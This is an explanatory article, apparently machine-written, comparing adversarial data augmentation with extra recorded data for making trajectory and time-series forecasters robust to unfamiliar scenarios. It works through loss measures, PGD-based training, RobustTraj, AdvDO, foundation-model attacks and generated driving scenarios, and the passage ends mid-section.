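# Adversarial Data Augmentation or More Original Data: Which Helps Forecasting Models on Unfamiliar Scenarios?

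## What is being compared, and what makes a scenario unfamiliar?

Trajectory forecasting means predicting where cars, cyclists or pedestrians will move over the next few seconds from where they have just been. Self-driving cars rely on it to plan a path. A forecaster is a learned model that makes such predictions, whether for movement or for another quantity that changes over time, such as electricity demand or temperature. Forecasters tend to do worse on situations that their training data cover poorly. To reduce this weakness, a team can record more data or use adversarial data augmentation, which means adding scenarios that an algorithm has altered or generated so that the current forecaster does badly on them.

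In *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control*, Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali (2022) compared adversarial augmentation with more original data for forecasting lane changes. Their data came from a driving simulator in which pairs of volunteers had to swap lanes within 135 metres of straight road. They trained a small neural network on 500 of these manoeuvres, all at speeds of up to 35 metres per second (126 km/h), and then tested it on faster ones. Collecting more targeted recordings is expensive, and they argue that random noise, though cheaper, does not reproduce the outliers that matter. They therefore built an adversary, a second network that distorts the recorded movements of the neighbouring car to make the first network's forecasts more damaging. On the fast lane changes, the forecaster trained against this adversary outperformed one trained on extra recordings. This is one small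 experiment, and how widely its result applies depends on what the extra recordings contained and what made the fast lane changes unfamiliar.

### Histories, futures and errors

A scenario is one example for training or testing. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) defines it as the tracks of all observed road users, together with a map and some details of the task. It splits each track at the last observed moment into a history and a future, and the forecaster must predict the future from the history and the map. The lane-change network uses no map, and its histories and futures each last 20 time steps. Four numbers describe a car at each step (two for position, two for velocity), so the network takes in 160 numbers for the two cars and returns 80 for the one whose path it forecasts.

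Training adjusts the forecaster's parameters to make a quantity called the loss small. A common choice is squared error. Write yₜ for the recorded position at step t of the future, ŷₜ for the predicted one, and T for the number of steps. Then, for one scenario,

mean squared error = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖²

and the training loss is the average of this over all training scenarios. Agarwal and colleagues trained their forecaster on mean squared error, computed over velocities as well as positions, before they brought in the adversary. Squaring makes large misses expensive: one of 8 metres costs as much as sixteen of 2 metres. The averaging matters more for unfamiliar scenarios. A kind of scenario that makes up one training example in ten thousand usually contributes very little to the loss, and a kind that is absent contributes nothing, so the loss puts no direct pressure on the forecaster to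 get it right.

Driving researchers prefer to report errors as plain distances. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formulas. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions, (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step alone. If a four-step forecast misses by 2 metres at every step, its ADE and FDE are both 2 metres and its mean squared error is 4. A forecast that is exact for three steps and then misses by 8 metres has the same ADE, but its FDE is 8 metres and its mean squared error is 16. The ranking of two forecasters can therefore change with the measure.

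Several futures are often possible, since a car nearing a junction may turn or go straight on. Many forecasters therefore return K candidate trajectories, commonly six, and the score counts only the best one. These scores are called minADE and minFDE, with K as a subscript. (Wang and colleagues pick the best candidate by its endpoint and use it for both measures, while Navarro and colleagues take the smallest value of each measure separately.) Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, tested a forecaster called QCNet on familiar data and found a final error of 2.17 metres with one candidate and 0.70 metres with six. Nobody can know in advance which of the six will turn out best, so a low best-of-six error is weaker evidence of safe behaviour than it looks. Some papers add a penalty when the forecaster gave the best candidate a low probability (the "Brier"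 versions). Others count misses, where no candidate lands within a set distance of the truth, or collisions between predicted paths and other road users.

Agarwal and colleagues used yet another measure for their final comparison. It combines squared forecasting error with how much worse the controller steering the car performs because of a bad forecast, so a percentage gain on it can't be converted into metres.

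### What "more data" can mean

The phrase covers additions that have little in common apart from making the training set larger.

More same-source data means further recordings drawn from the same distribution as the original data. The extra recordings in the lane-change experiment were of this kind, so they had the same limit of 35 metres per second. Doubling such a set helps the forecaster learn ordinary lane changes but adds none above that limit. Most real collections have no hard limit and contain a few unusual cases, so adding recordings slowly brings in more of them. If one recorded scenario in a thousand is rare, going from 10,000 recordings to 20,000 adds about ten rare ones.

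More varied data come from other places, sensors or conditions, or from a deliberate search for rare events. Recording real lane changes at 40 metres per second would add variety, but Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not test this. When data become more varied, several things usually change together. Yao and colleagues used two large public collections of driving scenarios, Argoverse 2 (250,000 scenarios) and Waymo Open Motion (576,000). Argoverse 2 supplies 5 seconds of history and Waymo 1.1 seconds, and the collections also differ in their maps and their rules for choosing which road user to forecast. Yao and colleagues had to convert both to a common format before they could train on one and test on the other. Even then, the larger training set did not by itself make forecasters more robust.

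Wang and colleagues describe a wide range of computer-generated data, from recorded scenes that are rotated, mirrored or stripped of some cars at random, to whole traffic situations invented by programs. Adversarial scenarios are generated scenarios optimised to make a forecaster fail. They differ from the originals in being both altered and targeted, so a fair experiment needs a random-noise control, which is a forecaster trained on randomly altered copies. Agarwal and colleagues included one, adding Gaussian noise of unit variance at every time step, and gave every augmented version of the forecaster the same number of additional examples. Unlike recordings, generated data can also include cars moving in ways that no real car would. Wang and colleagues note that altered motion has to respect vehicle dynamics, the road layout and the reactions of other drivers.

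For the same forecaster and test, adversarial training may beat adding more data from the same source but not adding more varied data. The lane-change result supports only the claim about same-source data.

### In distribution and out of distribution

Training scenarios can be treated as draws from a probability distribution over histories, contexts and futures. A test scenario is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that same distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The label is based on where a scenario came from, so it is a rough guide to whether a model will forecast it poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that a new dataset, which is commonly treated as entirely OOD, may contain many scenarios that the old training data covers well, and that the old dataset has sparse regions where the forecaster still does poorly.

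It helps to split the distribution into two factors, leaving the map aside:

p(history, future) = p(history) · p(future | history)

*The histories change.* Cars at 45 metres per second may obey the same physics as cars at 30, and their drivers may have the same habits. Only the distribution of histories has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. It does harm because the forecaster learned the relation between history and future only where it had examples. If those examples stop at 35 metres per second, many different networks can fit them equally well and still disagree at higher speeds. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) built a similar test from the first Argoverse dataset by removing from the training set every trajectory whose top speed exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at the median observed speed, so much of the driving they removed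 was ordinary. In other versions they removed left turns or right turns.

*The measurement changes.* The traffic is the same, but the instrument recording it differs. A forecaster in a working car receives tracks that perception software has reconstructed from cameras and laser scanners, not true positions. Wang and colleagues list the problems with these tracks: missed detections, two vehicles swapping identities, and sensors that degrade at night or in snow. Most benchmarks supply cleaned tracks. Yao and colleagues report that the Waymo tracks are less noisy than those in Argoverse 2, and they suggest this as one reason why forecasters trained on Waymo transfer badly, though they did not test the explanation on its own. Formally, this is another change in the histories, but it deserves separate treatment because the remedies differ. Recordings from many new towns, made with the same clean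 sensor, would do little to prepare a forecaster for noise, whereas deliberately disturbing the histories imitates the problem fairly directly.

*The relation between history and future changes.* The forecaster sees a familiar history, but the future differs from what usually follows it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which a car that slows down always lets another car complete its lane change first. A driver who slows and then speeds up again breaks the pattern. If such drivers are common somewhere, p(future | history) is different there, which is called concept shift. Moving from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left can have the same effect. Neither more recordings from the first country nor an adversary that only distorts histories can provide information about driving habits in the second.

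Real changes seldom occur alone. Wang and colleagues also list label shift, a change in the mix of futures. In driving, this often accompanies a change in histories, because fast histories lead to long future paths. De Vita and colleagues sort shifts by what is different on the road: vehicles in unexpected places, erratic behaviour, or new surroundings such as unseen road layouts and weather. A new city could bring all of these and alter both factors of the distribution at once.

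### Held-out, natural and adversarial tests

The usual way to test a forecaster is to set aside a random part of a dataset, train on the rest and measure the error on the part set aside. This guards against memorisation. Yao and colleagues point out that it is still an in-distribution (ID) test, even when competition organisers keep the test scenarios on a locked server, because those scenarios share the training data's sensors, map format, processing, geography and selection rules.

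Navarro and colleagues measured how much the choice of split affects forecasting error. They took about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, trained five forecasters on 70% of them, and compared the error on two further portions of 15% each. With a random split, the best-of-six final error on the two portions differed by 0.6% on average. They then re-split the same scenarios so that the last portion held unusual ones. Average error rose by 11% when these were the scenarios most relevant to safety, by 13% when they had atypical road layouts, and by 21% when they were crowded with irrelevant road users. In the last case, they also deleted those road users from the test scenes, so the 21% reflects both changes. They trained each forecaster only once per split, so the run-to-run variation is unknown, but the gap between 0.6% and 11% or more is wide.

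The same experiment shows that unfamiliar scenarios are not always harder. The atypical layouts were mostly straight, fast corridors. A deliberately crude forecaster with no access to the map or to other cars did slightly better on them, and its final error fell from 8.0 to 7.7 metres. The error of AutoBot, a much stronger forecaster, rose from about 2.5 to about 3.5 metres. The crude forecaster would look more robust if we compared only these changes, so any claim about robustness needs the error on unfamiliar scenarios as well as the increase over familiar ones.

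A natural OOD test uses scenarios that differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to any adversary. The lane changes above 35 metres per second qualify because human drivers produced them, though in a simulator, and nobody chose them for their effect on the forecaster. A larger example is *Shifts* (2021), a collection of vehicle tracks in which some test partitions match the training set in location and precipitation and others do not. According to De Vita and colleagues, the unfamiliar part includes two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, along with rain, sleet and snow. Such scenarios are hard to recognise from the history alone. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%, the best earlier detector in their comparison scored 56.8% on this dataset, and their own scored 71.0%. A team can't count on detecting every unfamiliar scenario and handing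 it to a backup system, which is a reason to want a forecaster that predicts well in these scenarios too.

In an adversarial test, an adversary produces the scenarios, and it is often the same one used in training. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, ran their finished adversary on held-out ordinary lane changes. A good score on their test shows that the forecaster withstands that adversary's distortions on histories it has not seen. This is useful if the concern is corrupted input, and such a test can also expose weaknesses that random sampling would take a very long time to find. A bad score is harder to interpret because, as Navarro and colleagues warn, simulated adversaries may move implausibly. If they do, the forecaster's error reflects the bad simulation more than any weakness that would appear on a road.

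Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the other. A forecaster that has learned to discount small distortions in a neighbouring car's track may still predict poorly at 45 metres per second, and one trained on many fast lane changes may still make large errors when someone deliberately shifts a few recorded positions.

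## How does training on adversarially altered histories work?

In standard adversarial training for forecasters, an algorithm searches for a small change to the observed positions or readings that makes the current forecast as wrong as possible. The forecaster then trains on the altered history, with the original recorded future as its target. Each round of training changes the forecaster, so the algorithm has to run a new search every time.

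### One step, worked through

Write x for the history, y for the recorded future, f(x; θ) for the forecast made with parameters θ, and L for the loss. The change to the history is δ, and no single reading may move by more than a limit ε. Training then solves

min over θ: E [ max over δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε: L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

where E is the average over the training scenarios. The inner maximum is the adversary's search. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever that search returns.

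Suppose a forecaster receives two readings, a = 10 and b = 12, and predicts the next one as 2b − a, which continues the straight line through them. It forecasts 14. The actual value is 15, so the squared error is 1. An adversary may move each reading by up to 0.5. The forecast is already too low, and raising a or lowering b reduces it further. The worst history the adversary can produce is therefore a = 10.5 and b = 11.5, which gives a forecast of 12.5 and a squared error of 6.25.

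Random noise of the same size does much less damage. If each reading moves up or down by 0.5 at random, the four possible combinations give squared errors of 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 and 6.25, an average of 2.25. In two of the four cases, the noise improves the forecast. The gap widens as histories get longer. With 100 equally weighted readings, targeted changes move a linear forecast 100 times as far as a change to one reading, while random changes largely cancel out and typically move it about ten times as far. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu et al.) reports a similar gap in forecasters built on language models such as GPT-4, where targeted changes hurt accuracy far more than random noise did.

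The outer step now adjusts the forecaster's two parameters, the coefficients −1 for a and 2 for b. One small step of gradient descent (with a learning rate of 0.001) on the altered history and the true value of 15 moves them to about −0.95 and 2.06. The forecast for the altered history rises from 12.5 to 13.7, and the forecast for the original history rises from 14 to 15.2. Because the forecast for the original history is now slightly too high, the most damaging change is now to lower a and raise b. This gives a forecast of 16.7 and a squared error of 2.9, against 1.7 for the old altered history. Adversarial training usually regenerates its altered histories because those in a fixed set may no longer be the most damaging once the forecaster changes.

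The most damaging direction cannot be read directly from a neural network's coefficients, so the usual method is to search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how a small change in each reading would affect the loss, moves every reading slightly in the harmful direction, and pulls back any that have passed the limit. It then repeats these steps, because the harmful direction can change as the readings move. Each repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with two repetitions takes roughly three times as long.

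For a linear forecaster, the worst squared error is (|original error| + ε × the sum of the absolute coefficients)². For 2b − a in the example, this is (1 + 0.5 × 3)² = 6.25. Training on this error therefore favours small coefficients as well as accuracy. A rule that repeats the last reading forecasts 12, an error of 3, but its only coefficient is 1. With the limit ε at 0.5, its worst squared error is 12.25, so 2b − a is still the better choice. With a limit of 2, the worst squared errors are 25 for the repeating rule and 49 for 2b − a. A large enough limit thus favours a forecaster that ignores the trend, which is sensible if the readings are unreliable but harmful if the car really is speeding up.

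### How far the history may move

The limit ε is a hard bound. The alternative is to allow any change but charge for its size:

min over θ: E [ max over δ: L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) − λ · c(δ) ]

Here c(δ) measures the size of the change, for instance as a sum of squares, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 15 in the two-reading example, the adversary's best move is to raise a by 0.1 and lower b by 0.2. The forecast drops to 13.5, the squared error is 2.25 and the penalty is 0.75. Under the hard bound both readings moved by the full 0.5, whereas under the penalty b moves twice as far as a, because the forecast depends on it twice as strongly. In this example λ must exceed 5, because otherwise the loss grows faster than the penalty and the adversary would change the readings without limit. With a suitable choice of c, the penalised form can also support guarantees over a set of nearby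 distributions. Agarwal and colleagues set up another variant of the game, in which the adversary's objective includes the damage to the car's controller.

Both forms keep the recorded future as the target, which makes sense only if the change is too small to affect what happens next. In *AdvDO* (2022), Cao, Xiao and colleagues point out that if a history changes a lot, a different forecast may reveal a weakness or be a sensible response to different driving. But small changes keep the altered histories close to the recorded ones. nuScenes, the public driving dataset they used, gives positions every half second. If each position can move by at most 0.5 metres along the road, shifting two neighbouring positions in opposite directions changes the apparent speed between them by at most 2 metres per second. That could make a car travelling at 30 metres per second appear to travel at 32, but not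 at 45. Any benefit at much higher speeds would therefore have to come indirectly, through the way training has changed the forecaster.

### Forecasters that draw random futures

Many trajectory forecasters are harder to train against an adversary than a two-coefficient rule is. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, a largely overlapping team, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), explained why plain adversarial training does poorly on these forecasters and developed the RobustTraj method in response. Their experiments mainly used AgentFormer, a neural network that forecasts from the history and a hidden random variable. It produces several candidate futures by drawing several values of that variable.

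These random draws weaken the adversary's attacks. PGD alters each reading according to how the loss responds to it, but that response depends on which value the forecaster drew. The search therefore follows noisy directions, and the forecaster learns to withstand attacks that are far from the worst. RobustTraj avoids this by attacking a version of the forecaster that always uses the average value of the hidden variable, so the same history always produces the same forecast.

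A stronger adversary also risks teaching the forecaster to ignore the history. The forecaster's first layers encode the history, and nothing prevents them from turning a 0.5-metre change in the history into a very large change in the encoding. The altered histories also keep shifting as the adversary adapts. If the encoding becomes too unreliable, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to predict a typical future regardless of the history.

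Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits, where it is easy to see. A network received the top-left quarter of a digit and had to draw the rest. It drew digits that fitted the quarter it received when trained on clean quarters, but drew the same digit for different quarters when trained on adversarially altered ones. Random black and white specks also caused this failure, but less readily. The failure can therefore happen in this type of network, but the experiment did not measure how often it happens with trajectories.

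RobustTraj uses two remedies for it. One is an additional loss term that penalises any difference between the codes for the original and altered histories. The other is to keep training on clean histories alongside the altered ones, so that part of the training data stays fixed. Together with the adversarial loss, they give the objective for the outer step:

loss on altered history + loss on clean history + β · distance between the two codes

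with β = 0.1.

Adversarial training also tends to make forecasts worse on clean data, which matters a great deal because cars hardly ever meet an attacker. To recover some of this accuracy, Cao and colleagues added generated scenarios. They shifted each road user's path in a random direction (forward, backward, left or right). To keep the scenarios drivable, they used a simple model of how a car steers and accelerates, discouraged collisions and kept each path in its lane. These shifts didn't depend on the forecaster's weaknesses, so the generated scenarios were not adversarial until the adversary attacked them along with the recorded ones.

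The team added these components one at a time to a slimmed-down AgentFormer with no map. The table gives the average displacement error in metres for the best of five candidates. The attacker may move each position by up to 1 metre, about as far as a standard car can deviate without leaving its lane.

| Training | Error on clean histories | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.05 | 11.53 |
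| Plain adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Adversary without random draws | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| + penalty on differing codes | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| + clean histories | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| + drivable extra scenarios | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Most of the protection comes from fixing the adversary, which cuts the attacked error from 9.20 to 4.35 metres. The later additions mainly restore accuracy on clean data. The extra drivable scenarios barely affect the attacked error, but they reduce the clean error from 2.19 to 2.11 metres, close to the 2.05 metres with ordinary training.

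When positions could move by up to 0.5 metres, the full AgentFormer had an error under attack of 5.09 metres after training only on clean data and 2.73 metres after RobustTraj, a reduction of 46%. RobustTraj raised the error on clean histories from 1.86 to 1.91 metres, or about 3%. Plain adversarial training reduced the error under attack by only 25% and raised the clean error by 35%. An earlier defence, which added adversarial examples to the training data, had an error of 4.35 metres under attack and 2.10 metres on clean histories. When positions could move by up to 1 metre, RobustTraj reduced the error under attack by more, from 8.57 to 2.86 metres, and raised the clean error by 5%.

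These gains depend on which attack the test uses. Cao and colleagues also tested the trained forecasters on an older attack that they had not faced in training and that restricts the altered paths more. At the 0.5-metre limit, this attack raised the error of the ordinarily trained AgentFormer to only 2.62 metres, and RobustTraj cut this to 2.14, a reduction of 18% instead of 46%. Plain adversarial training did worse than no defence, with an error of 2.86 metres. The same happened in five of the six combinations of network and attack limit they tried. Apparently, the loss of accuracy on clean data from plain adversarial training can outweigh its protection when the attack is milder, and natural scenarios involve no attacker.

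They also connected AgentFormer to a simple route planner. In each of ten attacked scenes, the planner caused a collision when it used the ordinarily trained forecaster, but it avoided all ten collisions with the RobustTraj version. They chose these scenes because the ordinarily trained forecaster failed in them, so the result doesn't measure the overall accident rate.

Cao and colleagues present adversarial attacks as a proxy for a forecaster's worst-case performance in unseen scenarios. Their experiments do not test this assumption, because every test scenario comes from nuScenes, either as recorded or under attack, and none is a natural out-of-distribution test. They also include no random-noise control, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from targeting the perturbations.

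### Keeping the attack itself drivable

RobustTraj limits only how far, in metres, the adversary can move positions, so the altered positions can imply a swerve or a burst of acceleration that no car could perform. Cao and colleagues designed AdvDO to rule out such motions.

Judging what a car could do is hard because acceleration has to be calculated from positions half a second apart. In nuScenes, the highest acceleration calculated this way is over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. An attack that used such values as its limits would produce impossible paths. AdvDO therefore first reconstructs a much finer path through the recorded positions. It searches for a sequence of accelerations and curvatures that a car could follow, using a model that links these controls to position, heading and speed.

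The adversary then changes the controls, and the model calculates the resulting positions. The adversary's objective combines the harm to the forecast with weighted terms for avoiding collisions, staying near the original path and remaining physically plausible. This is close to the penalised form, although the controls must also stay within hard bounds. Even with these restrictions, the attack raised forecasting error by more than 50% on general measures and by 37% on measures that reflect the effects on route planning.

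Cao and colleagues report that training on such attacks increased robustness by 54%. This doesn't show that AdvDO works better than RobustTraj, whose figure is 46%, because the two attacks differ. A forecaster could encounter a drivable history on a real road, which removes one objection to adversarial tests. But the history is still a small variation on a nuScenes recording, and the AdvDO experiments were designed to study attacks, their realism and their consequences for planning, not natural OOD scenarios.

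### Foundation models for time series

Evidence from outside driving is more recent. Time-series foundation models are large forecasters trained on data from many fields, such as energy, sales and weather, so they can forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of them on eight datasets. They limited both how many readings the attacks could change and how far they could move each one.

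TimesFM was the model most vulnerable to attack. Averaged over several attack strengths, PGD increased its error by 15 to 49 times its clean value, depending on the dataset. TimesFM was also among the most accurate of the six models on clean data. On the Solar dataset, it had the lowest clean error, 0.36, where 1 means the errors add up to as much as the series itself, but also its largest relative increase under attack. Good forecasts on a new series therefore don't imply resistance to attack. Because the six models differ in design and training data, the comparison can't show whether accuracy and vulnerability are causally linked.

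Altering the readings nearest the forecast did the most damage, much as b matters more than a in the two-reading example. Longer histories improved forecasts on clean data but gave the adversary more readings to alter. When the adversary could alter half of the readings, extending the history from 128 to 512 readings increased the forecasting error more than sevenfold.

Zhang and colleagues also found hidden gradients in a model called TimeMoE. It looked robust to PGD, which raised its error by only 4% on the Jena Weather dataset. TimeMoE sends its inputs through different parts of the network, and they think this switching disrupts the gradients that PGD relies on. An attack that uses no gradients, and instead tries changes in random directions and keeps those that increase the error, raised the error on Jena Weather by 41%. It also did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets. Anyone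 who had trained or tested TimeMoE with PGD alone would have overestimated its robustness.

The first version of *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, from May 2025, diagnosed these weaknesses and left adversarial training to future work. The December 2025 revision adds adversarial fine-tuning, which further trains a finished model on attacked histories. According to its abstract, this produces "substantial robustness gains, even with out-of-domain data". These gains are in resistance to attack, and they reportedly appear even when the fine-tuning data come from another field. That would make the method easier to apply, but it doesn't show that the method lowers error on a natural OOD test.

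The evidence from finance is less clear. *RobustFTS* combines adversarial training, restricted to realistic market changes, with random noise and a detector that flags attacks. This defence raised the rate of robust predictions from 12.4% to 73.2% and increased error on clean data by 2%. These headline figures cover clean and attacked data but not natural changes in the market, and they don't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the other two components.

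### State-space forecasters

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, give the fullest before-and-after figures. Their forecaster, SpaceTime, is a network that carries a hidden state forward and updates it with each new reading. They required the adversary to avoid triggering an alarm that monitors the incoming data, instead of limiting the size of its changes. They argue that a real attacker worries more about detection than about an arbitrary size limit. They trained SpaceTime on clean data, attacked it, and then fine-tuned it on the attacked histories with the true futures as targets.

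The table gives their mean absolute errors on three public datasets. The alarm here was a small neural network that reconstructs the history and flags possible tampering when the reconstruction is poor.

| Dataset | Clean error, before → after | Change | Attacked error, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 → 0.01274 | +5.6% | 0.06922 → 0.06549 | −5.4% |
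| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | −30.8% | 12.06 → 10.10 | −16.3% |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | −3.4% | 380.3 → 367.2 | −3.4% |

Error under attack fell on all three datasets, but only the traffic result looks much like a defence. On traffic, the attack added 0.057 to the error before fine-tuning and 0.053 afterwards, though the improvement came with lower accuracy on clean data. On US births, the attack added almost nothing before or after fine-tuning, so nearly all of the gain under attack is the gain on clean data. On river flow, the attack added 1.44 before fine-tuning and 2.75 afterwards. The fine-tuned forecaster was more sensitive to the attack, but its error under attack still fell because its clean forecasts had improved so much.

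In another experiment, the forecaster predicted a single customer's hourly electricity consumption 12 hours ahead. Fine-tuning lowered the clean error from 48.18 to between 46.20 and 46.36, depending on the limit placed on the adversary. Anand and Pappas attribute this to reduced overfitting, meaning the altered histories kept the forecaster from fitting quirks of its training data too closely. This is plausible, but the fine-tuned forecasters had also received more training than the original, and Anand and Pappas did not compare them with forecasters given the same extra training on clean or randomly perturbed histories. They also give no attacked error for the original forecaster on the electricity data, so these results cannot show whether fine-tuning made it more robust.

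Their analysis also explains why some forecasters are easier to attack. If the hidden state tends to grow from one update to the next, a small change early in the history grows with it, and the damage from an attack can rise exponentially with the length of the history. Growth in the part of the network that produces the forecast has the same effect as the forecast gets longer. In a small test on noisy sine waves, the error under attack increased with the lengths of both the history and the forecast.

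The attack used in these experiments may have been weak. When Anand and Pappas switched to an alarm based on the size of the forecasting error, PGD left the error on US births almost unchanged, at 379.5. A much simpler attack, which rescales the history by as much as the alarm should allow and needs no access to the forecaster, raised it to 922.4. Fine-tuning against PGD alone could miss such weaknesses. None of their experiments includes a natural OOD test. The 31% improvement on river flow was measured on unattacked data from the same benchmark series, and they did not check whether it would hold for a different river.

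## How are whole new scenarios generated, and do they help?

Small changes to a history leave the road and traffic mostly unchanged. Other methods redraw the road, insert a car or send existing cars along new paths, so they can produce sharp bends and near-collisions that the original data lack. But these new scenarios have no recorded future, so the forecaster has no target to train on.

### Where the missing future comes from

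Suppose a recording shows one car following another at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Both keep going, and the following car covers 45 metres in the next three seconds. A program then edits the history so that the leading car is standing still, 20 metres ahead. A driver who braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop after about 16 metres. If the program keeps the recorded future, the training target still has the following car travelling 45 metres, through the stopped one.

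The forecaster cannot detect that this target is wrong. If half of its training scenarios with this history are real and end at 16 metres, and the other half are edited and end at 45, the single forecast with the lowest mean squared error is the average, 30.5 metres, which is more than 10 metres past the point of impact. Adding more edited scenarios moves the forecast closer to 45 metres. It also lowers the training loss, because the targets agree with one another more often, so the error cannot be seen in the loss. A forecaster that produces six candidates could keep the two outcomes separate, but it would still predict driving through a stopped car as a likely outcome.

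For an edit this large, a team needs a simulator, a route planner or another learned model to supply a new future, and each introduces its own errors. Simulated drivers brake according to rules that a programmer chose, and planners search for good routes, which real drivers don't always take. A learned model is least reliable for the rare situations that the team wants to add, because its training data also contains few of them.

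The problem is smaller for a driving policy, a program that chooses a car's speed and steering. A simulator can run the policy, compute where the car ends up and count the crashes, so nobody has to specify the right trajectory in advance. Researchers have therefore used several of the best-developed generators on policies or planners, and the results are only indirect evidence about forecasters.

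### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, edited the map. Their program takes a recorded Argoverse scene, turns it so that the car faces along the x-axis, and shifts every point on the map sideways:

new y = y + f(x − b)

The function f is zero for negative values and b is 5 metres, so the road under the car and just in front of it stays where it was. Beyond that, f produces a single turn, two turns in opposite directions or a series of ripples. In one example, f(x) = 0.002x³ for 10 metres and then continues in a straight line. By the end of those 10 metres, the road has moved 2 metres to the side and turned about 31 degrees.

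A car may be going too fast for the new bend, so the program calculates the highest speed at which the tyres would still grip, √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravity and R is the radius of the tightest bend. For a radius of 20 metres, the limit is 11.7 metres per second. If the recorded car was faster, the program reduces the speeds in its recorded history. It then tries up to 60 variants of each scene and keeps the one in which the largest share of the forecast lies off the road.

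Forecasts from LaneGCN, one of the three forecasters Bahari and colleagues tested, left the road in 1% of the original scenes and 66% of the edited ones. The other two left the road in 63% and 82% of the edited scenes. A simple rule-based method that follows the centre of the lane stayed on the road almost every time, which suggests that a car could drive these bends. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads, and LaneGCN's forecasts left the road at some of these places. They show examples but no failure rate, so it is hard to know how common the problem is on real roads.

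These tests can be run without a recorded future, because a map is enough to show that a forecast has left the road. Retraining does need a future path, and Bahari and colleagues do not explain how they obtained it. Bending the recorded path along with the road would not be enough. A car that covered 45 metres in three seconds on a straight road could cover only about 35 on a bend with a limit of 11.7 metres per second, so the program would have to slow the car's future motion as well as its past motion.

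Bahari and colleagues continued training LaneGCN, a forecasting model, on a mixture of original and edited scenes. The share of edited scenes in which its predictions left the road fell from 66% to 46%, while its average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres. However, they report results on the real places only for the version before retraining, so it is unknown whether retraining helped there. They also did not retrain on randomly chosen bends, so the benefit of searching for the most damaging ones is unclear.

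The gain could plausibly carry over to real roads. Bahari and colleagues observed that in most training scenes the history is enough to predict the future, so a forecaster can do well while making little use of the map. The history contains no sign of an edited bend, so the forecaster has to use the map to predict the path correctly. They describe this explanation as speculation and support it with a few examples in which the original LaneGCN continued straight ahead and the retrained one followed the road.

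### Searching for near-collisions

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) presents STRIVE, a method that searches for ways other cars could cause a given planner to crash. It starts with eight-second scenes from nuScenes, keeps the road and the first two seconds of traffic as recorded, and changes the traffic in the remaining six.

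STRIVE uses a traffic model, a network trained to produce plausible futures for all the cars in a scene. The model describes each car's future with a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder converts these numbers into accelerations and then into a path that a car could follow. STRIVE adjusts the latent vectors, rather than the positions themselves, until some car comes close enough to hit the planner's car. Penalties keep the vectors likely according to the traffic model and close to those of the recorded scene, and discourage the other cars from hitting each other or leaving the road.

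Another search looks for a route that would have avoided the crash. If it finds none, the method discards the scenario, since a planner can't learn much from an unavoidable crash. With a simple rule-based planner, the search for crashes succeeded in 27.4% of the scenes, compared with a crash rate of 1.2% before the changes. The search for escape routes succeeded for 86.8% of those crashes.

Rempe and colleagues used these scenarios to tune the planner's settings, such as its maximum speed and acceleration, not to train a forecaster. The table shows how often the planner crashed in scenes held out from tuning.

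| Tuning | Ordinary scenes | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and generated scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for dangerous scenes | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Tuning on both kinds of scene together made the planner better in generated scenes but worse in ordinary ones. Using separate settings, with a small network that selected when to use them, prevented the decline in ordinary scenes. It did not make ordinary driving safer than before tuning, but there was little room for improvement, since even the best settings for each scene would have left a crash rate of 3.2%. Many of the remaining crashes in generated scenes happened because the planner could not change lanes, which tuning could not fix.

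Training a forecaster on STRIVE's output could also teach it the wrong probabilities, because STRIVE adds new futures to ordinary recorded histories. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 recordings of a certain kind, another car cuts in. If a team adds one generated cut-in for each recording, about half of these histories will end with a cut-in, and the forecaster will learn to expect one half of the time. That estimate would be badly wrong even if every generated future were drivable. The team could give the generated scenarios less weight, but to choose the weight it would need to know roughly how common cut-ins are.

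### Starting from the crash

Searching for a crash is slow and often fails. In *Adv-BMT*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) start with the crash and work backwards. Their program picks a moment in a recorded Waymo scene and places a new car so that it touches the recorded car. It chooses the new car's heading at random and sets its speed relative to the recorded car's. A network trained to predict traffic both forwards and backwards in time then reconstructs how the new car got there, in half-second steps.

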